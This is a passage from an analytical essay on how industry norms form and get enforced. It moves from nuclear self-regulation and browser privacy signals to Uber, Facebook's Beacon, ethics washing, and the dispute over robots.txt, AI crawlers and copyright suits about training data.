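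INPO kept these grades from the public but disclosed serious problems to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered the plant to close.

Insurance added to the pressure. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. American law also makes every operator contribute if damages from a major accident anywhere exceed the owner's private cover. Reddy argues in an essay on insurance and AI that this gave each company a financial stake in how safely the others ran their plants.

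In the second game's terms, inspectors were very likely to discover a careless operator, and the penalty could be the loss of the plant. Operators also had less to gain from cheating than chemical companies did, because regulated utilities competed little with one another. But companies benefited from following INPO's rules too. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns. Nuclear safety was therefore partly like the file-format game, in which companies follow the rule because they benefit from it. This makes INPO less clear evidence that penalties are what make companies comply.

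Observers disagree about how much the regulator mattered. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, argues that if the NRC disappeared, INPO would keep plants running just as well. Nobody can test this, since INPO has never operated without the NRC. The oil spill commission gave two examples of what can happen when a regulator steps back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The government also left electric utilities to manage their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission chose these cases as warnings, so they don't show how often such schemes fail.

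New reactor companies may now be providing a better test of this view. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. The newer companies have not yet had the savings that established operators enjoy. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. If the economists are right, that culture will spread less easily to the new companies than it did to the utilities.

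### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Chemical plants and reactors differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered. Two privacy signals for web browsers are more alike. With both, the browser sends the user's privacy preference to a website by adding one short line to every request for a web page.

The Do Not Track signal dates from 2009. Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and eventually Google built it into their browsers, and in 2011 Mozilla reported that 17% of American Firefox users had switched it on. Websites were free to ignore it, and those that depended on targeted advertising had good reason to. Hils and colleagues count nine companies that publicly said they would honour it. One advertising trade body left the talks on a common standard after Microsoft announced that it would turn the signal on by default, and another left in September 2013, according to the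 National Law Review. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the web standards body's final statement on the signal, recorded that too few companies had adopted it to justify further work.

Privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control in 2020, but fewer than ten websites had adopted it in February 2021. The law began to matter after that. *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes California's rules for this signal and for Do Not Track. A business that receives Global Privacy Control must treat it as a valid request not to sell or share that person's data. For Do Not Track, a website only had to disclose how it responded, so it could lawfully announce that it did nothing.

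In August 2022, California's attorney general announced the first settlement over the signal, in which the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. A background paper by the California Privacy Protection Agency lists twelve states that require businesses to honour such signals. From January 2027, California will require every browser to offer one.

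Compliance has grown since the first penalty. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found 212 websites honouring the signal in November 2022 and 814 a year later, although the two counts cover slightly different groups of sites. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues found that 44% of sites complied in December 2023 and 45% the following April, counting only sites that appeared to sell or share data and whose response they could check.

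So more than half of those sites were still breaking the law. In 2026 the privacy firm webXray visited over 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address with the signal on. It concluded that Google kept tracking users in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50% (CalMatters, 2026). Google said the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for purposes other than advertising. Their objections may be valid, since a cookie alone doesn't prove that anyone sold or shared data.

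In their replies, both companies insisted that they honour people's choices, whereas under Do Not Track a company could simply say that it didn't. The newer signal has done much better on the third test of acceptance, which is whether breaches draw excuses or penalties.

The low compliance also fits the calculation in the second game. Californian regulators imposed a little over $4.2 million in privacy penalties of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, according to *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Thousands of websites sell data, so the average penalty per site was small. A proper test would also require data on how much a site earns by ignoring the signal, which companies don't publish.

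*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) attributes Do Not Track's failure to its reliance on self-regulation. This is probably right, though co-author Sebastian Zimmeck co-founded Global Privacy Control. Comparing the two signals can't isolate the effect of penalties, because Global Privacy Control is also clearer, which makes it easier to follow as well as to enforce. The Do Not Track standard never defined what a website had to do on receiving the signal, whereas Global Privacy Control refers to selling and sharing data, which Californian law defines.

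Legal backing also did not determine which signal companies adopted first. After the European Union passed its data protection law, an advertising trade body designed a signal that records whether a visitor has consented to tracking. By February 2021, more than 6,700 of the 100,000 most popular websites used its latest version, while fewer than ten used Global Privacy Control. Both signals had a privacy law behind them, but the advertisers' signal helped companies justify tracking people, while Global Privacy Control let people tell them to stop. Global Privacy Control was also only four months old. Still, companies facing a legal duty seem to have preferred the way of meeting it that cost them least.

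### Companies that move early

Penalties don't easily explain why some companies accept an expensive rule before anyone can punish them for refusing. For example, some countries require oil companies to prepare a "safety case", a document that identifies a rig's hazards and explains how the company will control them. Shell prepared safety cases in the United States, where no law required them, and urged the rest of the industry to do the same.

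Defenders of the penalty view can reply that Shell tightened its safety rules after two men died in a gas leak on one of its platforms in 2003, so it had recently experienced the consequences of an accident. They can also argue that a very large company may receive so much of the benefit of a better reputation that it gains by paying for improvements even if other companies contribute nothing. King and Lenox make this argument about DuPont. In the second game, a company that gained $7 million from its own $6 million clean-up would choose to do it whatever the other companies did.

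Other early moves save money. The chemical company Dow worked with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, on a project that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. But the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* adds that the group then approached 65 other companies about similar projects and none accepted. Some may have doubted that they would save as much. Even so, the refusals count against the view that companies adopt whatever pays. Managers have to notice an opportunity and want to take it, and example and persuasion can help with both.

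Almost any generous act by a company might protect its reputation or head off a law, so the view is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance which penalty a company fears. It also assumes that somebody wants to punish companies that break the rule, so it is better at explaining why rules last than where they come from. California, for example, fined companies for ignoring Global Privacy Control after researchers, privacy groups and a few businesses had designed the signal and argued for it.

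### What this view predicts for AI

AI developers are likely to keep promises that work like shared file formats. A common way of describing a model or reporting a flaw helps any company whose customers and partners use it too, so such rules should spread without much policing.

Promises to delay or withhold a model resemble the second game, because a developer that waits while its rivals don't will lose customers to them. The view predicts that many companies will sign such promises, including some with poor safety records, and that the wording will describe procedures more than results. It also predicts that companies will more reliably do what outsiders can see, such as publishing a policy, than what they can't, such as giving testers enough time. Promises will become firmer when legislators threaten to act and weaker when the threat recedes. Companies will be most likely to break them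 when a rival is about to release something better, because that is when they gain most by doing so.

The nuclear example is somewhat encouraging for AI, since there are only a few frontier developers and a disaster at one could discredit them all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for them from nuclear power and aviation, and one model RAND outlines for AI security is an industry consortium that certifies its members. But AI developers compete far harder than electric utilities did. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors with access to the companies' internal operations, and penalties larger than the value of reaching the market first.

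The view would be hard to defend if frontier developers repeatedly kept burdensome promises while their rivals broke the same ones and faced no consequences.

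## The view that companies set norms to settle questions before the law does

Example and penalties both help explain why a company might accept limits on its own conduct. But some critics think companies more often sponsor norms to get people used to something they already do, or to convince legislators that no new law is needed.

Their best argument is that a company can launch a product in a week, while a legislature may take years to pass a law about it. By then millions of people may rely on the product, and rivals may have copied it. The product may also have weakened existing legal protections by lowering people's expectations of privacy, because some American privacy protections cover only what people can reasonably expect to keep private.

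A norm of this sort permits a practice without requiring it, so the company only needs people to stop objecting. The four tests of acceptance still help, but they have to be applied to the older norm the company wants to replace. Suppose people once expected companies to ask before collecting their data. If outsiders no longer expect this, rivals have also stopped asking, and nobody makes excuses for not asking, then the old norm is gone and the company has succeeded.

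### Zuboff's four steps

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, describes how this happens in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Her title refers to businesses that collect data about people's behaviour, use it to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions. Ebsworth's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism Book Review* (2020) and Diggit Magazine's *The age of surveillance capitalism* summarise the four steps she thinks such companies follow to establish their practices.

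1. Incursion: the company enters a space that people had thought of as private and takes data without asking.
2. Habituation: it stays there as long as it can and ignores complaints, hoping that people will get used to it.
3. Adaptation: if the protest succeeds anyway, the company announces changes.
4. Redirection: it draws attention elsewhere and goes back to behaving much as before, sometimes by a different route.

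Google Street View is one of Zuboff's examples. In 2007 Google began publishing photographs of American streets without asking the people who lived there. After complaints, it blurred faces and number plates but kept taking photographs.

The scheme is hard to disprove. A protest that fades counts as habituation, one that succeeds counts as adaptation, and if the company later launches anything similar, a critic can call that redirection. Zuboff doesn't think companies always win. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), she writes that societies can contest surveillance capitalism democratically and may even outlaw it. Another of her essays, *Caveat Usor*, describes a defeat for Google, which had made old personal information permanently easy to find, including a notice about a Spanish lawyer's foreclosure from years before. Spain's data protection agency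 ordered Google to remove such links, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court agreed that people could demand this.

### Companies that plan to change the law

Some companies go into business with a plan that relies heavily on changing the law, which Barry and Pollman (2016) call "regulatory entrepreneurship" in their paper of that name. Uber's app, for example, matched passengers with drivers in cities, many of which allowed only a limited number of licensed taxis to carry them. Ordinary lobbying, by contrast, usually protects a business that is already legal.

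Uber started operating before the law was settled. New technology makes this easier, because a company can argue that the officials who wrote the old rules didn't have its product in mind. In San Francisco, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop, and in Paris it paid the fines that its drivers received. It also tried to become "too big to ban" by subsidizing fares to attract customers. At one point it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25% and paid drivers the difference.

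Uber then used those customers to put pressure on officials. When Virginia ordered Uber to shut down, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him. The company also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told officials to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car and linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

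Barry and Pollman point out that a company like Uber may not care whether legislators amend a law or officials just stop enforcing it. Non-enforcement is less secure than an amendment. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber's popularity also didn't protect its unlicensed service in France, which the company suspended in 2015 after police detained two of its executives.

When a company does win, it may change the law only as much as it needs to. Tesla wanted to sell its electric cars directly to customers, which many American states prohibited to protect car dealers. The law it won in New Jersey allowed up to four dealerships, and only for companies that made zero-emission cars and had a licence there before 2014. Tesla was essentially the only company that qualified.

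### News Feed and Beacon

Twice in fourteen months, Facebook tested what its users would accept, with very different results. In September 2006 it launched News Feed, a single running list of whatever a person's friends did on the site, from posting photos to changing their relationship status. The Nation's *About Facebook* reports that 700,000 people, about 8% of users, joined protests against it. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008), the researcher danah boyd argued that anyone willing to make the effort could already see the same information, and that users were upset mainly by a sense of exposure. Facebook added privacy controls but kept the feed, and the protests subsided. The company's chief privacy officer later said students had told him that they hated it at first and now "can't live without it".

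Beacon followed in November 2007. When a Facebook user bought or rented something on a partner site such as Blockbuster, Beacon told the user's friends unless the user had opted out. *Facebook retires once-embarrassing Beacon advertising system* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) describes a man who bought his wife a diamond ring as a surprise, and Facebook told her and all his friends. The campaign group MoveOn started a protest group on Facebook that attracted over 50,000 members, less than 0.2% of users. Within a month Facebook had agreed to ask users before sharing anything. According to CNNMoney, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and added a setting to turn Beacon off. In September 2009 Facebook agreed to close Beacon as part of a $9.5 million legal settlement, according to *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (AP, 2009).

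The size of the protest does not explain the difference. The Nation's *Facebook's About-Face on Privacy* credits MoveOn's leadership and its specific demands that Facebook ask users first and let them refuse the whole programme with one click. The campaign also drew critical press coverage and unsettled some advertisers. Jeff Glueck, then head of marketing at the travel site Travelocity, told Digiday for *'Reinventing advertising'* that his company quietly withdrew because enrolling people by default was too dangerous. Facebook needed partners like Travelocity, so their doubts probably carried more weight than the same number of user complaints.

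People also got more out of News Feed than Beacon. Those who protested against News Feed also read it, and many came to like it. Beacon gave retailers free endorsements but offered shoppers little and could embarrass them. Facebook could say that News Feed only rearranged what users had chosen to post, but Beacon shared information they hadn't chosen to post, such as their film rentals. Beacon also carried more legal risk, since two law professors argued that putting people's pictures in advertisements without consent might be illegal.

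Two launches can't show which of these differences mattered most, but Facebook's next step provides some evidence. Glueck says that Beacon turned into Facebook Connect, a hugely successful product, in his view, that let people log in to other sites with their Facebook accounts. Like Beacon, Connect linked Facebook to what people did elsewhere online, but users chose to log in with it, and it saved them from remembering another password. This suggests that many people objected less to the link itself than to getting nothing from it and not being asked.

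Jeffrey Chester, a privacy campaigner, told Digiday that Beacon "wasn't killed" and had only changed form. He thinks Facebook expects to announce something, face an attack, retreat a little and keep the basics, which are Zuboff's third and fourth steps. Chester may be right, though the protest did uphold a norm against broadcasting people's purchases without permission. It did much less to stop Facebook from collecting the data.

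### Zuckerberg's claim that the norm had changed

In December 2009 Facebook changed its privacy settings and made public some details that users had been able to restrict, including their lists of friends. The next month Zuckerberg told an audience in San Francisco that people had become comfortable sharing more information with more people. He said Facebook was updating its service to match this change in social norms, although the company was itself doing a great deal to create the new norm.

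What people did on Facebook was weak evidence for Zuckerberg's claim. The Nation had reported that four out of five users never changed the default settings. It also described a Carnegie Mellon study in which some students said they would be extremely worried if a stranger knew their class schedule, yet 40% of those students had posted it. About a third of the students in the study didn't realise how easily people outside their university could see their profiles. Zuckerberg made the mistake Granovetter warned against, inferring what people believe from what a crowd does. He also predicted that people would soon stop presenting themselves differently to colleagues and friends. Rough Type's *From context collapse to content collapse* notes that most people instead looked for new ways to keep the two apart.

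Regulators did not accept that the old norm had gone. Grimmelmann (2009) had already proposed in *Saving Facebook* that the law treat changes that overturn users' expectations as unfair trade practices. In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving people by telling them they could keep information private and then making it public. It called the December 2009 change both unfair and deceptive. Facebook settled, agreeing to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside audits for twenty years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken that agreement.

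Facebook therefore failed the third test, because breaking the old norm still brought penalties. But it had roughly 800 million users by the time the FTC acted, and neither settlement ended its advertising business. Critics can fairly say that Facebook gained more from being early than it lost from the penalties.

### Ethics washing

A company can also try to influence the law by appearing to behave well already. "Ethics washing" means advertising ethical principles, staff or research to avoid criticism or regulation while changing little about the products. A published code of ethics does not by itself prove ethics washing, because the term implies that the company's conduct differs from what it publicises.

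For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had set up review processes, documents and software tools, but these often had little effect on what their companies released, because product teams made the decisions and had deadlines to meet. Ethics staff were more persuasive when they could say that a regulator might object or that a flaw would make the product worse. They had more trouble getting action on harms that were legal and didn't affect the product's quality.

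These accounts come from a small group of employees, and nobody checked them against the products. Still, they suggest that ethics washing can happen without anyone being cynical, if the company gives sincere staff too little power. They also suggest that using an ethics team to fend off regulation weakens the team, since the prospect of regulation is one of the team's best arguments.

### Anti-regulatory AI

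In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend the criticism from codes of ethics to technology. They borrow an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers can use code to reduce the law's burden on them. File-sharing networks, for example, made copyright harder to enforce. Yew and Judge describe two ways AI companies can do something similar with tools they promote as protecting the public.

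One strategy is avoidance, or arranging an activity so that existing rules don't seem to cover it. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. They encrypted the data so that neither could read the other's customer records, and Google stressed that this protected people's identities. The encryption also supported an argument that privacy law, which mostly covers identifiable data, did not apply. Federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices without gathering their data in one place, supports a similar argument. Google told the European Union in 2021 that such methods would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets. A third example is synthetic data, which computers generate and companies can use in place of real people's data or copyrighted work.

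Yew and Judge call the other mechanism "change", meaning influence over future rules. Google argued that the EU's AI Act should exempt open-source software because such software was vital to innovation, and the final law did so with some exceptions, though what counts as "open" is disputed. Their next example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, which companies describe as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety promises but too new to write into law. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, Anthropic called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge also think that automated methods of making models behave well can draw attention away from human oversight and make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

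The argument about evaluations is the most important for AI safety. If tests are reliable enough to decide whether a company should release a model, it is fair to ask why they are too unreliable for a regulator. The two positions are compatible because a company can revise a mistaken test in a week, whereas a legislature may take years. After legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A critic would reply that Anthropic had first helped to weaken the bill.

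Yew and Judge catalogue statements and cases which show that these tools can serve a company's interest in lighter regulation and that companies have cited them for that purpose. The catalogue doesn't show whether legislators changed their minds as a result. Google asked for an open-source exemption and the EU granted one, but others wanted it too, and the EU might have included it anyway. Yew and Judge also say they are not arguing that the tools fail to protect people.

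### Whether the motive matters

One reply to the critics is that a norm can protect users even when a company adopts it for its own benefit. End-to-end encryption spares a messaging company the expense of answering many government requests, because the company can't read the messages. It also keeps users' messages private.

The same reply applies to some of the companies that broke the rules. New York raised its number of taxi licences from about 12,000 to 13,000 over seventy-five years, while Uber added nearly 12,000 cars in four years. Barry and Pollman explain that licence holders had a strong reason to defend the limit, while each passenger lost too little to fight it. A company that gained from change could organise those passengers. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) similarly argues that such rule-breaking can create opportunities for democratic feedback that critics overlook. But Uber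 also pushed for less insurance and looser background checks than regulators wanted. Passengers could judge those much less easily than a fare, and public support is better evidence that a norm is good when people can see what they are giving up.

Motive doesn't determine whether a norm will last, either. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords insincerely, and activists used them against it. Similarly, no law had required Facebook to promise users control over their information in the way it did, but once it had, the FTC could accuse it of deception. An insincere promise can be used against whoever made it only if it is specific enough to break and somebody has the power to act on it, so companies that understand this have a reason to keep their promises vague.

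### What this view predicts for AI

If the critics are right, AI developers will often act first and discuss the rules afterwards, for example by collecting training data without asking. They will also be more willing to let people opt out than to ask permission. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) predicts that people will almost inevitably have to hand over personal data to use generative AI, because developers need data to compete and people will come to depend on their products.

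This view also predicts that developers will publish their own safety standards while legislators are considering binding ones. So does the view that rules need penalties, but the two differ on how companies will respond if legislators propose making those standards compulsory. A company that worries mainly about free riders should welcome such a law, while one that wrote its standards to avoid legislation should oppose it or support only a version it already meets, much as Tesla did in New Jersey.

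Facebook's experience suggests that developers will find it easiest to normalise a practice when its critics also enjoy the product. Developers will probably have more trouble when critics get nothing in return, particularly if those critics can sue or persuade the developer's business customers to leave.

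## Does widespread use of training data make it accepted?

AI developers built their models largely from text and images that other people had put online, and they rarely asked permission. By the time most owners noticed, millions of people were using the resulting products. If a company can make a practice normal simply by doing it early and on a huge scale, this one should have become normal. The developers also disregarded an older norm about automated copying, which websites and search engines had followed for almost thirty years.

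### The bargain behind robots.txt

In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a way for websites to tell crawlers what to leave alone. A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and copies them. Under Koster's convention, the owner of a site posts a small text file called robots.txt, which names a crawler and lists the pages it should not visit. These two lines ask GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to stay away from an entire site:

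```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A well-behaved crawler reads a website's robots.txt file first and obeys it, but it could fetch the forbidden pages as easily as any others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022 and stated in the standard that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

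The convention survived without enforcement because both sides gained from it. Search engines needed pages to index, and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. Few sites wanted to keep Google out, so Google lost little by staying out of those that did.

AI training changed this because a chatbot that has learned from a website can answer a question without sending anyone there. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, reported that in June 2025 Google's crawlers fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, and its count probably missed some visitors who came from phone apps, but neither could explain a gap that large.

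Search engines now send fewer visitors too. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to robots.txt, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared above the results, people clicked an ordinary link in 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary link in 15% of visits. Pew did not conclude that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

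### How developers justified training

Developers often describe their data as "publicly available". The phrase is accurate for a newspaper article that anyone can open, but it blurs the difference between permission to read something and permission to copy it. Authors do not give up their copyright by posting their work online.

Developers also compare training to how people learn by reading. William Alsup, the first American judge to rule on the training of a chatbot, found a version of this comparison convincing. He likened authors' fears of competition to complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well", according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*. The comparison supports the claim that learning from a book differs from reselling it, but it is weaker on scale, because no schoolchild reads millions of books or writes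 for millions of customers at once.

AI companies argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI and Meta have argued that unlicensed training is both legal and necessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models*. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, went further and told an appeals court that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security.

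AI developers offer an opt-out, so they use data unless its owner objects. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that sites could block its web crawler, GPTBot, and other developers followed with crawlers that sites could block by name. In a January 2024 post about its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI wrote that training was fair use but that it provided an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do".

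In that sentence, OpenAI concedes more than its legal argument requires. If anyone may train on a public web page, OpenAI owes the page's owner nothing. By saying that offering an opt-out is right, OpenAI accepts that owners have some claim to be heard. But an opt-out leaves most of the work to owners, who have to learn about each crawler and refuse it. Refusing now also doesn't remove what a developer has already copied.

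### How websites responded

Many website owners did object. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, examined the websites behind three large collections of training text. According to *terms.txt*, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in those collections in April 2023. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of it, and over a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites.

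Later studies cover different groups of sites, and the choice of group changes the answer enormously.

| Sites | Date | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Top news sites in ten countries | End of 2023 | 48% (OpenAI's crawlers) |
| 1,000 most visited sites worldwide | August–September 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| One million most visited sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| 3.4 million sites in five EU countries | October 2026 | 0.7% to 3.8%, by country (any AI training opt-out) |

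The two middle rows come from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), which also checked older copies of sites' robots.txt files. Blocking of GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced the crawler, while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed flat from 2023 to 2025. Website owners were therefore refusing the crawlers that gave them less in return, not crawlers in general.

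The last row and the news figure come from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026). Lawenda crawled sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and looked for any signal refusing AI training. Under EU law, developers may mine content they can lawfully access unless its owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires them to respect such reservations.

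Lawenda's other results make it hard to treat silence as acceptance of training, even if about 98 or 99 sites in 100 have not objected. Where a platform such as a web-shop builder opts its customers out by default, between 60% and 95% of their sites carry the opt-out. Where customers have to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% do. The same shopkeepers would therefore appear to object to training or accept it depending on the platform's default.

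One company's decision can change a country's opt-out rate. Shoptet, a popular online shop platform in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, seems to have added an opt-out from AI training to its default settings in August or September 2026. By October, its template accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Whether a default like this counts as the shop owner's own decision is an open question in EU law.

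The count also misses many refusals. Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that many developers train on. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it tend to be missing from any list built from the archive. In a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list.

Refusals have also changed what is available for training. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. According to Lawenda, 60% of the reputable sites with such a file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer that obeys the files will collect less news from reputable sites than one that ignores them, which gives it a reason to ignore them too.

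### Crawlers that ignore the file

Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues spent 40 days watching 130 bots that identified themselves when visiting a university's websites. The researchers varied the robots.txt rules and found that bots complied less with stricter ones. Crawlers for AI search products rarely read the file. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has an interest in publicising the problem, and neither figure includes bots disguised as human visitors.

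Companies accused of ignoring robots.txt do not usually claim a right to ignore it. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler to reach sites that had refused it. Perplexity dismissed the accusation as a sales pitch and argued that an assistant is not a crawler when it fetches a page because a user has just asked about it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would class this as a dispute over application, because it concerns whether the rule covers Perplexity's assistant.

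American courts have given robots.txt little support so far. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology websites, sued OpenAI for allegedly ignoring its robots.txt files. It relied on a law against bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling concerned only that law, so a website might still succeed under another, such as trespass law. Three days later Stein also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about industry practice (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

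### Attempts to replace the request with a price

Site owners can only make requests through robots.txt, so several groups have tried to build something stronger. *terms.txt* argues that people are using the file as a licensing system when it only lets them state a preference. As evidence, it notes that GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and the one they most often explicitly allow. Owners are trying to negotiate, but they cannot specify a price in the file.

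Cloudflare can turn crawlers away because its customers' traffic passes through its network. In July 2025 it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, though Lawenda explains that in practice it asks the owners of new domains whether they want this. Cloudflare also began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. Only 0.3% to 2.1% of the Cloudflare sites in Lawenda's five countries use its ready-made robots.txt file, which customers have to switch on. These figures understate Cloudflare's influence because blocks inside its network don't appear in a site's files, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

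In September 2025, publishers and web companies including Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets a site attach licence terms to its robots.txt file. A publisher can ask for credit, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time a model uses its work in an answer. No large AI developer had agreed to honour RSL when it launched, and publishers depend on developers to pay the fees they set.

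The IETF started a working group on AI preferences in early 2025 to agree on a vocabulary that would let sites, for example, allow search but refuse training. The group missed its August deadline because members could not agree on the terms. While they were still negotiating, Cloudflare introduced its own vocabulary, Content Signals, and Shoptet adopted it. In Lawenda's October 2026 crawl, Content Signals accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones, so two companies had put a standard into wide use in two countries before the official group had agreed on one. This seems to fit the first-mover advantage that Finnemore and Hollis describe, although here it went to companies helping sites opt out rather than to those training AI.

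### What the courts have decided

By the end of 2025, copyright owners had brought more than 70 infringement suits against AI companies, according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. In the American cases, judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be found fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it turns the original into something with a new purpose.

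Alsup ruled in June 2025 in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit brought by three authors over the use of their books. According to his summary, reproduced on Barry Sookman's blog (2025), training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent central library. Alsup went further in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these cases, writing that pirating books a company could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on them and immediately deletes them. He did not need that rule to decide the case.

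Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and a different judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the payment is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or roughly $72 billion for 482,000 books, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it thought it might win.

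Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in Kadrey v. Meta, but his reasoning was very different. He worried that AI could "flood the market" with competing work and weaken the incentive to write. Meta won largely because the authors had not produced evidence of such harm, and he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that his ruling left open whether Meta had infringed copyright by the way it downloaded pirated books.

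In the most important American ruling on training data in 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in September that the AI company Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Ross's contractors used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions and answers, and Ross trained its system on them. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company copied a direct competitor's material for a very similar purpose.

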